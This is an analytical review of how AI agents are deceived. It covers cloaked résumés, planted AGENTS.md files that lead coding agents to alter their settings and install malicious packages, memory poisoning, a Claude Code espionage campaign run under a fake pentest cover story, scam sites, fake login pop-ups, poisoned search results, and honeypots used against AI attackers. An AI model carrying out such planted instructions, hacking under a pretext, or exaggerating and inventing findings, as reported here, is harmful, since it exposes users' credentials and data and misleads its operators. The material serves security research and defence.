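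A cloaked page doesn't need to contain a command. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five invented job candidates. For one, Natalie Carter, the server gave AI visitors a résumé with inflated titles and extra claims of leadership. OpenAI's Atlas browser scored her at 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that human visitors saw, she scored 26 and came last. The other four scores were identical both times, so the altered résumé very probably caused the change. SPLX sells AI security and reports only one ranking for each condition.

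In this case the agent did hold a false belief. The inflated résumé is an invention, but the server also masked the honest one from the agent. A recruiter who opened the page to check would find the honest version and no sign of tampering. Orison could use the same arrangement to hide its lapse notice without telling the agent anything false, by showing the notice to people and leaving it out of the page for agents.

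A separate page for agents isn't necessarily an attack. According to the software company WorkOS, TIME converted its pages to a plain-text format in July 2026 and sells one advertisement per page aimed at AI agents. An auditor who finds two versions of a page therefore has to work out whether the difference would mislead anyone.

### Orders disguised as project notes

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an instruction in a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Programmers put files with this name in a project folder to give coding agents standing instructions, such as how to run the tests, and the agents read them when they start. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes the planted file as plain text disguised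 as ordinary engineering notes.

The malicious request was in plain view, near the end of a long document. This is repackaging, because the attacker needed the agent to read the request and take it for routine setup work. There is also some mimicking, because the file's name borrows the authority of whoever owns the project. The pages of harmless guidelines show that repackaging was the main intent, since they are useful mostly for making one request look normal. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents refuse a short request to install the package.

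Forever's researchers ran the attacker's file on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the installation. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so they would have affected later sessions in every other folder.

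The researchers wrote a separate file for Anthropic's Claude Code. In it, they requested a change that would send the agent's traffic to an attacker's server, which they described as the company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change about half the time, which exposed the user's login token. The two rates are a poor basis for comparing the agents because the files contained different requests.

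Forever demonstrated that a website can save such a file to a visitor's computer without a click, but nobody knows whether that happened to this customer (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Forever also claims that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but this figure comes from its own data, which David could not check.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, ran a larger experiment on a similar disguise. They planted code that steals a secret in the test files or build settings of 20 real software projects, then gave Codex ordinary jobs in those projects, in 1,920 runs. The theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the job was to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it was to install the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent fixing a bug inspects code selectively,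 while an agent told to run tests treats the test files as tools and doesn't audit them. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn about the code more often but did not significantly reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports contrary results from a small November 2026 test of four boundaries that coding agents were not supposed to cross, including a planted instruction and a planted package. With a neutral project file and nothing to block them, the agents crossed in 4 of 60 runs. None crossed in 30 further runs with the planted package. A script error left a protective gate in place for many of the other runs, which makes part of the comparison unreliable. Disguise may also explain some of the gap between these results and Forever's, since Forever used a document that an attacker had written to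 make the request seem routine.

### Hostile text stored as fact

An agent with long-term memory can do the repackaging for the attacker by saving hidden text as a useful fact. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Invisible text near the bottom states that ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends ABC.

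The attacker masked the text from the user and invented the claim. When the assistant saved the text, it was repackaged from a stranger's advertisement into an entry among the user's own notes. An agent that would question the claim on a web page may rely on it as established fact when it appears in those notes. The deceived agent in turn deceives the user who calls ABC.

An attacker may not need a web page. TechRadar also describes MINJA, a 2025 attack that uses only ordinary queries to the agent. The attacker starts with queries that spell out the false connection, then shortens them step by step until the telltale wording is gone and only the poisoned record remains. On GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the attack got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. These models are small and old, and according to a January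 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, the figures came from idealised conditions.

### A spy campaign with a cover story

Users can deceive agents too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

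Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful actions, so the operators needed to give it an acceptable reason to break into networks. They said that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. The story was well chosen because companies hire outsiders to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and most of the technical steps are the same as in a real intrusion.

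The operators' software also used Claude to break each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and handed these to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances carrying them out could not see the larger plan.

A human chose each target, and Claude mapped the network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In Anthropic's example, this took Claude one to four hours, after which a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude then collected passwords and tried them on other systems. At one technology company, it searched the databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value, and a human approved what to take. Claude kept written records throughout, so operators could resume a campaign or pass it on. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to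 90% of the tactical work.

The operators told Claude that its attacks on computers were defensive testing. This is repackaging, like Eisenhower's cover story for the U-2, because they left the attacks visible and lied about their purpose. They also split the work into separate tasks, which is closer to masking because it hid the overall attack.

Anthropic states that the operators' cover story convinced Claude, but its evidence doesn't fully establish what Claude believed. The company published no transcripts and did not compare Claude's responses to the same requests with and without the cover story. Some of the smaller tasks might have seemed so ordinary that Claude would have done them for anyone. The cover story probably mattered more for the instances that planned the attacks, because they saw more of the plan.

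The story worked for a while in individual conversations, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the operation. Anthropic spent ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

### Too much to read

The evidence on dazzling is thin. To test whether a flood of documents makes an agent miss an important record, a tester would have to keep that record the same, vary the amount of genuine but useless material around it, and count unfinished tasks as well as wrong answers.

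The available experiments address this only indirectly. Markovic reports that the planted AGENTS.md file was 13 kilobytes long, and that its length and mundane tone both helped it get through. The length would count as dazzling and the tone as repackaging, but the reported results don't separate their effects.

Zhu and colleagues varied the wording of the user's request. Requests with many typing errors and vague phrasing made Codex slightly less likely to raise the alarm and slightly more likely to run the malicious code, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The noise also came from the user, whereas an attacker using dazzling would have to put it in the project.

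Very short, incomplete requests had a clearer effect, cutting the odds of a successful theft by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. They write in one place that such requests make the agent stop before it reaches the malicious code, and in another that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the code. If the first explanation is right, the agent was safer because it did less, so the result doesn't show that it copes well with confusion.

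There is even less evidence for contradictory material. *DRNOISE* pairs a false document with true records that contradict it, but its measure, conditional deference, would not count an agent that gave up in confusion.

Monitors have a more obvious problem with excess. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. The archive covers two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The search returned an overwhelming number of false alarms, many of them examples in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Nobody arranged this to fool Google, so it isn't a deception, but an attacker could exploit it by placing a working injection in an article that appears to explain the subject.

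High volume can also backfire. The operators of the espionage campaign sent thousands of requests at their peak, at several operations per second. Anthropic took that pace as proof that the AI was working autonomously.

### Are these just failures of access control?

A security engineer could object that many of these attacks succeed because the agent has too much access, and that talk of false beliefs adds nothing. For example, browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, under a rule called the same-origin policy. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* tested browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In several of them, this protection depended on the agent resisting prompt injection, and the researchers used ChatGPT Atlas to steal data from one site through another. An agent that could not read both sites could not have leaked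 the data, even if it had been deceived.

The objection is right about the damage, since deceiving an agent doesn't give it powers it lacks. But an attack is a deception if the attacker relies on the target believing something false, regardless of the damage. Only attacks that meet this condition can be sorted into the six categories by the attacker's main intent.

Some cases do not involve deception. A crawler that opens a link in invisible text, as it would open any other link, has no false belief about it. The poisoned test files are harder to classify. A simple script that runs every test would also have run the malicious code, so in many runs the agent's judgement probably played no part. In other runs Codex noticed the code and warned the user, so the disguise mattered and could fail. An earlier demonstration by NVIDIA combined existing access with deception. A compromised software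 component that could already run code on the machine planted instructions in an AGENTS.md file, which then misled Codex.

The file in the Downloads folder is a clearer case of deception. Markovic reports that agents refuse the short request to install the package, but Codex carried it out when it came inside a long set of guidelines. The wording changed the result, though both versions would have needed the same permissions. In the espionage campaign, too, an honest security tester could have given Claude the same tools and permissions. The operators lied about who they were and what the work was for, and limiting Claude's access to its own files or accounts would not have exposed the lie.

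## Which known attacks work by showing the agent something false?

Some attacks put something false in plain view of the agent, such as an imitation shop, an invented article or a tempting button. They falsify only one or a few of the agent's observations, so checking other evidence could still expose the lie. As with the hiding attacks, the category labels are interpretations.

### Imitation shops

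In 2026, a fake online store for the supermarket chain ALDI reached the top of Google's search results through a paid advertisement. It offered a television on wheels, which the real ALDI doesn't sell, alongside fake low-stock counters and trust seals. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents the case and tests what agents do on similar sites.

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on their own computers, because real scam sites soon disappear and an agent tested on one could lose real money. The rebuilt sites have working checkouts that move no money. Some copy a known brand (mimicking), and others present a lender, landlord or investment firm that never existed (inventing). The agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. Before the step that would harm the user, every site displays a sign of the fraud, such as a deposit that doesn't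 count towards the rent. The researchers had to add this sign to about half of the sites, partly because many real victims learn the truth only after paying, so the test is easier than the real web in this respect.

Six models took the harmful step in 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of runs on scam sites. They completed at least 94% of tasks on 53 honest sites built the same way, so they weren't avoiding scams by refusing everything. Agents went ahead in 28% of runs when the harmful step was making a payment, but in only 2% when it was giving away passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Sites that impersonated a brand or an authority succeeded in about 14% of runs, compared with 34% for investment fraud. The two groups of sites may also differ in what they ask for, so these figures don't cleanly compare mimicking with inventing.

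In 220 of the 492 runs that ended badly, the agent had mentioned a risk specific to the site. One agent noted that it would have to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, and then paid. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether the sites were scams, the models recognised 97% of the sites as scams, and 95% of those that had deceived them.

These agents are hard to classify under the working definition of belief. An agent that describes the 200-rouble fee correctly has no false belief about the fee, though it acts as if the business behind it were genuine. Most agents that went ahead despite a concern gave the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as permission for any charge below it. Some of these payments look more like mistakes about what the user wanted, though Wu and colleagues count every one as a deception.

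Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams, cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested and lowered task completion on honest sites by 3 points. Removing the fake reviews and seals, which scammers invented to reassure people, made no clear difference. If anything, agents fell for the plainer sites slightly more often.

### Imitation login pages and dialogs

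Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, built genuine and false login pages for 15 invented services, from banking to health. A false page might have a misspelled address, look-alike letters or a security warning. In one setting, the user gives the agent the address and tells it to sign in, so the user has already been deceived and the agent is the last check. Across seven models, the share of runs in which the agent sent account details to the false page ranged from 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model).

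In a second setting, the agent sorts an inbox that contains a phishing email, and nobody has asked it to sign in anywhere. Every model leaked less but also left more genuine requests undone. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of genuine requests on which it took no action rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Because it ignored most genuine requests too, its lower leak rate doesn't show that it learned to tell a copy from the original.

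One of the eight warning signs in this test, an unencrypted connection, involves no imitation. The address is correct, but an eavesdropper could read the password. Opus 4.8 signed in on 90.6% of these pages when told to, compared with 9.4% of pages with a misspelled address. Each sign accounts for an eighth of the false pages, so excluding this one would lower the model's overall leak rate from 31% to about 23%.

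An agent has to know what the original looks like to spot a copy. Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents each service's true address and told them to compare addresses. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and five of the seven models both leaked less and completed more genuine logins.

An attacker can also add a false login prompt to a page that doesn't require one. For *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 ordinary web pages and added a pop-up to each that presents logging in as necessary to continue. The pop-up has a close button, and the attacker doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do. Across 1,175 tasks and four models, agents clicked through to the false login page in 93% of runs and entered the user's data in 86%.

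These rates are far above the 2% that Wu and colleagues found for passwords and similar details. The models in *LoginTrap*, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are older. Guo and colleagues also had two other models screen the wording of each pop-up and sent it back for revision if either model seemed unlikely to click. The 86% rate therefore comes from a polished attack on models that developers have since replaced, and a scammer's first attempt on a current agent would probably succeed less often.

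Agents that operate a whole computer read its screen, so an attacker can display a false system message there. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an attack in which one model examines the agent's last three screenshots and another writes a pop-up to match them. Both buttons close the pop-up, but the attack counts as successful only if the agent clicks the one that accepts the false message, so an agent that merely dismisses the pop-up isn't counted as fooled. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) puts imitation pop-ups inside advertising banners, where an attacker might buy space without controlling the rest of the page. Ferrag and colleagues report that on phones, attacks that inject false elements into an agent's surroundings have succeeded in up to 93% of attempts.

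An attacker can also imitate the user. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security company Manifold Security used another browser extension to forge that click, which made the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant did not check whether a person had clicked. This is mimicking, but the failure was in ordinary software. The language model received a task that appeared to come from its user, with no suspicious text to detect.

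### Invented articles and recommendations

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated four miniature internets with a total of 15,476 articles about people, companies and events that don't exist, so a model can't answer questions about them from memory and has to search. In the attacked version, the agent's first search returns one extra article at the top, whose false claims are backed by made-up studies, figures or quotations. All the true articles remain available.

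With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. People who used the same search tool dropped only from 98% to 93%, although this was a small sample from one of the four worlds. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, so it hardly looked further when sources conflicted. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

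Newer models have the same weakness when they write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and combine the results into a report with sources. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents to support it. They ran two research systems with three models each and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that only quoted or refuted it. No report endorsed it without a false document, but 54.7% did with one.

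The document's form mattered more than its supposed origin. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when it appeared in what looked like a research paper, compared with 37.5% for a social media post. Attributing the document to an obscure institution instead of a high-ranking one lowered adoption by 14.8 points. An attacker can easily copy the layout of a research paper, so a paper's appearance is poor evidence that anyone did the research.

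Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents put too much trust in whatever a search lists first, but they placed their false article only at the top. Zhu and colleagues varied the position and found almost no difference in adoption, which was 66.2% with the false documents at the front of the results and 64.5% with them at the back. Their agents seem to have relied more on a document's relevance than on its rank, so a forged document may not need to reach the top of the results.

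Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access had all classified it as misleading. Three of those models then powered the research systems that accepted the documents' conclusions. The models could recognise the falsehoods when checking them was their only task, much as the shopping agents could recognise scams when asked.

An attacker may need to post only a comment, not a whole document. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, noticed that differently worded questions on a topic often lead agents to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can contribute to. A comment on one such page could therefore reach many users. To simulate this without polluting the real web, they took the search engine's summary of a single page and added about 13 words praising something that doesn't exist.

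In the research system Co-STORM, the altered page turned up in 61% of runs, and the fictional product or service appeared in 31% of all reports. One report on Mexican food near Austin called Sol Azteca, an imaginary restaurant, "highly recommended". Among reports whose searches had returned the altered page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in at least two thirds, while an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%. These systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. A mention is also a weaker result than an endorsement, since a reader might choose one of the real restaurants on the same list.

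After an early version of this work became public, moderators of a subreddit on medical supplements realised that their community was a target of similar manipulation and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. With one planted summary, about 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

### Lures on the page

Web designers have long used dark patterns, which are page designs meant to steer visitors into choices they didn't intend to make. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 web tasks built around such designs and 100 more saved from live websites. Every task can be finished without falling for the trick. On the 600 built tasks, the tricks worked on six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. On copies of the pages without the trick, no agent made the unwanted choice.

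Only some of these tricks are decoys. A bright, oversized button that draws the agent away from the plain one it needs is a decoy, as is a pop-up that pushes a different product. A pre-ticked box for premium shipping is masking, because it works best if the visitor overlooks it. A false count of people viewing an item is an invention.

The gap between agents and people was much larger for false signs of popularity than for hidden additions such as the pre-ticked box. False claims about what other shoppers were buying worked on people in 17.7% of attempts and on the agents in 60% to 94%. Hidden additions worked on people in 54.5% of attempts and on the agents in 50% to 86%.

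These designs work on people partly because people get tired. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) describes a "resignation effect", in which visitors accept the default or give up personal information to avoid the effort of resisting. Agents don't tire in this way, yet designs that put obstacles in front of the right choice worked on them in 86% to 100% of attempts. Cuvin and colleagues suggest this may be because agents have a strong tendency to follow instructions.

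They also conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the tricks' success rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. But the smallest completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so it may often have failed before the trick could affect it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 37.6% of the tricks when it could reason only briefly and 71.2% when it could reason at length, but OpenAI's o3 showed no such rise.

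A decoy can apparently work even after an agent has dismissed it. In one task, Gemini had to find the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular one before it sold out. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another air fryer. With more room, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the product was worth buying, and bought it.

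Warnings helped less here than on the scam sites. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions made the tricks only about 12% less effective on average. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) added advertisements, redirections to other sites and similar lures to test shops, and likewise found that prompts telling agents what to avoid were often insufficient. This is possibly because an agent warned about scams can stop, while an agent in a genuine shop with a misleading page has to keep going and pick the right button.

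Tests of dark patterns provide little evidence about decoys meant to waste an agent's effort. Cuvin and colleagues recorded whether the agent made the unwanted choice and whether it finished the task, but Orison's bargain supplier could use up the agent's searches even if the agent avoided the unwanted choice and finished the task.

### What a filter for commands would find

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions aimed at the agent, but they would find few or none in most of these attacks.

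| Attack | False thing the agent encounters | Is there an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Scam sites (Wu and colleagues) | A shop, lender or landlord | Only what a site asks of any customer |
| False login pages (Ahmed and colleagues) | A sign-in form, sometimes reached from an email | An ordinary request to sign in or verify an account |
| Login pop-ups (Guo and colleagues) | A claim that the visitor must log in to continue | Borderline |
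| False articles (Shah and Ozgur; Zhu and colleagues) | A made-up finding | No |
| Planted recommendations (Zhang and colleagues) | Praise for a fictional product or service | At most an advertising phrase |
| Dark patterns (Cuvin and colleagues) | A false claim or a misleading layout | Sometimes, as a slogan on a button |

The false articles are the clearest cases. Zhu and colleagues excluded planted commands, so their 54.7% comes entirely from false content. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of evidence even more narrowly. Each task has a clean and a misleading version that differ only in the chart, with the same steps, available actions and scoring. Even if the misleading chart changes what the agent does, a filter that searches the page for commands would find none.

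Guo and colleagues' pop-up works by showing the agent a false message that visitors can't continue on the website without logging in. They classify it as prompt injection, and it does push the agent towards a button. Thousands of honest websites truthfully display the same message, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also stop agents from using those sites.

The sentence about Sol Azteca raises a similar problem, because it tells readers to "choose" the restaurant, as advertisements do. Zhang and colleagues tried simple detectors that looked for anomalies in what the agents read and wrote, but these didn't reliably find the planted text. Discarding everything from forums and similar sites blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

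### When the source itself works for the deceiver

The double agent's counterpart is a tool or another agent that the target relies on but the deceiver controls. Ferrag and colleagues list compromised plugins and hostile interference between agents among the threats to AI agents. Because of their design, the experiments with planted text also give some idea of what such a source could do.

Zhang and colleagues placed their own software between the agent and the search engine. When a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added the false sentence and passed everything else on unchanged. A malicious search tool could do the same, and the agent would receive the same text. The tool could insert the sentence every time, whereas a Reddit comment reaches the agent only when its page appears in the results, as happened in 61% of Co-STORM's runs. About half of the reports exposed to the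 sentence mentioned the fictional product or service, so inserting it every time might raise the share of all reports that do so from 31% to around 50%.

A controlled source can also time its false report. When Zhu and colleagues introduced their false documents at the start of the research, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports. The rate was 44.2% when the documents arrived during the research and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Later searches may displace a false claim introduced early, but there is no time for that if a fellow agent submits its findings last. Zhu and colleagues inserted documents rather than corrupting an agent, so their results are only indirect evidence that a late false report from a fellow agent would be especially dangerous.

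The fellow agent doesn't have to be working for the attacker. DeerFlow, one of the two systems in that study, divides the work between a planner, a researcher and a reporter. The researcher keeps the documents it retrieves in its notes and passes them to the reporter, including any false ones. WebThinker, the other system, condenses its evidence and writes the report section by section. When the false documents were present from the start, WebThinker adopted their conclusion in 27.7% of reports, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. Condensing probably removed some of the false claims. It didn't protect against false documents that arrived late, however, and in some runs WebThinker recalled a false document it had found early and used it in the final text.

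If Orison secretly controls the certificate-checking service, the buyer's other tools still return accurate information. The purchasing agent could detect the false result by also looking up the certificate in the official register, but it probably wouldn't. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites before paying a suspected scammer, neither model consulted any in 100 runs.

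## How well do fully staged environments fool AI agents?

In a staged environment, the deceiver also controls the sources an agent would use to check a false claim. If a purchasing agent checks the vendor directory, the expiry dates and the delivery logs, it finds that they match, because Orison wrote all three.

Matching records are normally good evidence. If each of three records had a one in ten chance of wrongly favouring Orison, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in a thousand cases. But if one deceiver writes all three, they are all wrong together, and checking the second and third adds nothing. The agent can't tell whether the records are independent, so an agent that checks all three may end up more confident in the false story than one that stopped after the first.

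The best evidence comes from companies and researchers who build staged environments for AI agents that break into computers. Defenders own the network, so they can fill it with false machines and record every command the intruder sends. Most of these environments also contain something real for the intruder to find, so defenders can measure how often it pursues the false targets instead. The category labels are again interpretations.

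### False computers among real ones

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents software for running such experiments on networks of virtual computers. One network copies the layout of Equifax's, the credit bureau from which attackers stole about 143 million Americans' records in 2017. The defender adds honeypots. In a "layered" version, the defender also puts fake data in the honeypots and plants fake passwords that open them, so an intruder that tests a password finds that it works.

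One test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as the intruder and gave it ten attempts in each condition. It stole data in two attempts when there were no decoys but in none under any of the three decoy arrangements, where it spent 88% to 92% of its commands on the decoys.

The fall from two thefts to none is weak evidence. If the decoys had no effect, both thefts would occur in the ten undefended attempts about 6% of the time. The model was also a poor attacker, failing eight of its ten attempts without decoys. The share of wasted commands is stronger evidence. Elsewhere in the study, the layered defence added 10 honeypots and 50 fake passwords to networks of 20 to 50 computers. If the proportions were similar here, an agent choosing computers at random would have wasted far fewer commands.

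This is mainly decoying, because the defender benefits from every command the agent wastes, even if the agent eventually recognises the honeypot. Singer and colleagues also ran scripted attack programs, which don't use a language model. Decoys alone usually delayed these programs without stopping them, because the programs had time to try every path. Stopping them usually took a defence that detected contact with a decoy and restored the infected computer. A faster agent than Claude 3.7 Sonnet might likewise have got past the decoys.

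Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tried a wider range of tricks in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Their six strategies and 15 techniques exploit weaknesses of language models, such as biases and limited memory. Some steer the agent away from a real asset. Others trap it in a loop or plant honeytokens, which are fake passwords or keys that expose whoever uses them. The defences protected all 11 test machines, which were "capture the flag" practice computers on which an attacker has to find a hidden string.

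Steering an agent away from an asset counts as hiding, a honeytoken is an invention, and a loop is a decoy because it only has to use up the agent's effort. Techniques that exploit how a model splits text into tokens aren't deception if they only make the model malfunction, because they cause no false belief.

Most of the 15 techniques don't use prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes an earlier system, Mantis, that combined decoys with injected commands. Eleven successes out of eleven is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% on similar machines. A practice machine is also small and has only one target, so a few false trails cover much of what an agent can find.

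### A working copy of the target

Recent experiments often use ARTEX, a program released in July 2026 that directs a team of AI agents to break into computer systems. According to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), it automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. The FBI warned in November that criminals had used it worldwide since at least August. In one series of break-ins at financial companies in South Korea, the attackers stole the personal records of about 67,000 people, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026).

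*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a fully staged environment. The defence starts before any attack, when one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads a web application's code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. Another agent designs lures, such as decoy pages and fake passwords.

An ordinary program called a router then watches each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake password, opens a decoy page or sends an attack to one of the listed places, the router marks the visitor as an attacker and sends all its later requests to a copy of the application, which has its own network, storage and fake secret.

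The researchers tested Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each task was a web application with a publicly documented security flaw, and the attacker had to find a way in without being told what the flaw was. A grading program checked whether the attacker succeeded on the real application and, for ARTEX, on the copy.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with lures and copy | Attack worked only on the copy | Planted secret reported as genuine |
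|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded | 0 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The router typically moved ARTEX to the copy after five or six requests, in under half a minute. In a typical run, the copy handled more than 90% of ARTEX's requests. ARTEX's attacks often still worked there because the copy had the same flaws as the original. Success was therefore no evidence that ARTEX had reached the original, though it is usually one of the best signs an intruder has of being in the right place.

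The zero compromise rate on the 40 original tasks is based on 31 valid runs. Seven other runs didn't count because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool, and two didn't count because the application or its setup failed. Roh and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 11.6% on the tasks from both sets that ARTEX could solve without a defence. The Opus 4.8 result probably overstates how well the defence works, because the model that designed the lures had received observations of Opus attacking these same tasks.

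The researchers also tested an augmented version, with stricter rules and a language model that added new lures during the attack. Opus 4.8 got through this version once, compared with five times for the original, but the difference could be due to chance. ARTEX got through neither version. The lures the defender prepared in advance were apparently good enough, at least in a single session of about 25 minutes.

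The planted secrets are the best evidence of whether ARTEX was fooled. Across both versions of the defence, the researchers found a planted secret in ARTEX's records in 55 runs. ARTEX had reported it as a genuine finding in 30 of these, questioned it in seven and left it out of its findings in 18. The 30 reports would also have misled an operator who relied on them, although five of them dismissed some other item as a decoy. In 20 of the 30 runs, none of ARTEX's attacks had worked even on the copy, so a lure alone had produced the false report.

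Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secret in 80 runs. It may be harder to fool than the other attacker, but the two had different instructions, and the researchers collected their answers in different ways.

Under Bell and Whaley's scheme, the copy counts as mimicking because it imitates an application the attacker has already found and believes is real. The planted secrets count as inventing. The router also hides the original, but the setup depends on the attacker using the copy, so its main purpose is showing.

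It is less clear how much of the protection came from deception. The researchers compared their defence with no defence, not with a router that refused requests from marked visitors. Refusal might have protected the applications just as well, although the attacker would have known it had been noticed. Each result also comes from one run per task, and ARTEX's database sometimes carried information from one task to the next.

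Routing was also easy because each attacker came through its own dedicated connection, so the router never had to tell attackers apart from other visitors. On the open internet, an attacker that changed its identity would be treated as a new visitor and could access the real application until it triggered another lure.

### What a "context bomb" is

The term "context bomb" changed its meaning during 2026. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a July paper from a company that sells decoys, used it for a short text hidden in a decoy that triggers an AI model's safety rules, so that the model or its provider halts the attack. In 152 runs with five models, the share of runs that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. The effect is strong, but it isn't deception, because the agent stops when it encounters a forbidden subject and needn't believe anything false about the network.

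In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) extended the term to nine traps, most of which depend on what the agent concludes. Tracebit tested them on seven models in 773 runs. Each agent had a limited account in an imitation of a company's cloud system and two hours to reach objectives such as accessing protected data or gaining greater privileges.

The press article *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The first claim is slightly misleading, because in the original report the 91% is the fall in the average number of objectives reached per run, from 2.48 to 0.23, with all nine traps in place. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70.

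The model cost per completed objective rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, in the six models with complete records. Much of that increase reflects failed runs, because the calculation includes the money spent on them. The cost of a run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9.

The most effective single trap whose results the report highlights was a forged security report that listed vulnerable resources as decoys. It used no fake target. With this document alone, runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 across four models, and some agents gave up early even though real targets were available. Although the document was forged, the trap is best classified as repackaging because its purpose was to disguise something real as something worthless. The result is unusually direct evidence that repackaging can change what an agent does.

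Another trap gave agents encrypted material that took work to crack. With the model GLM-5.3, all ten runs still reached an objective, so the success rate alone would have shown no effect, but the agents took an average of 31.2 minutes to reach their first objective instead of 4.0. This is almost purely decoying, and the delay is a measure of wasted effort, which tests of dark patterns lack.

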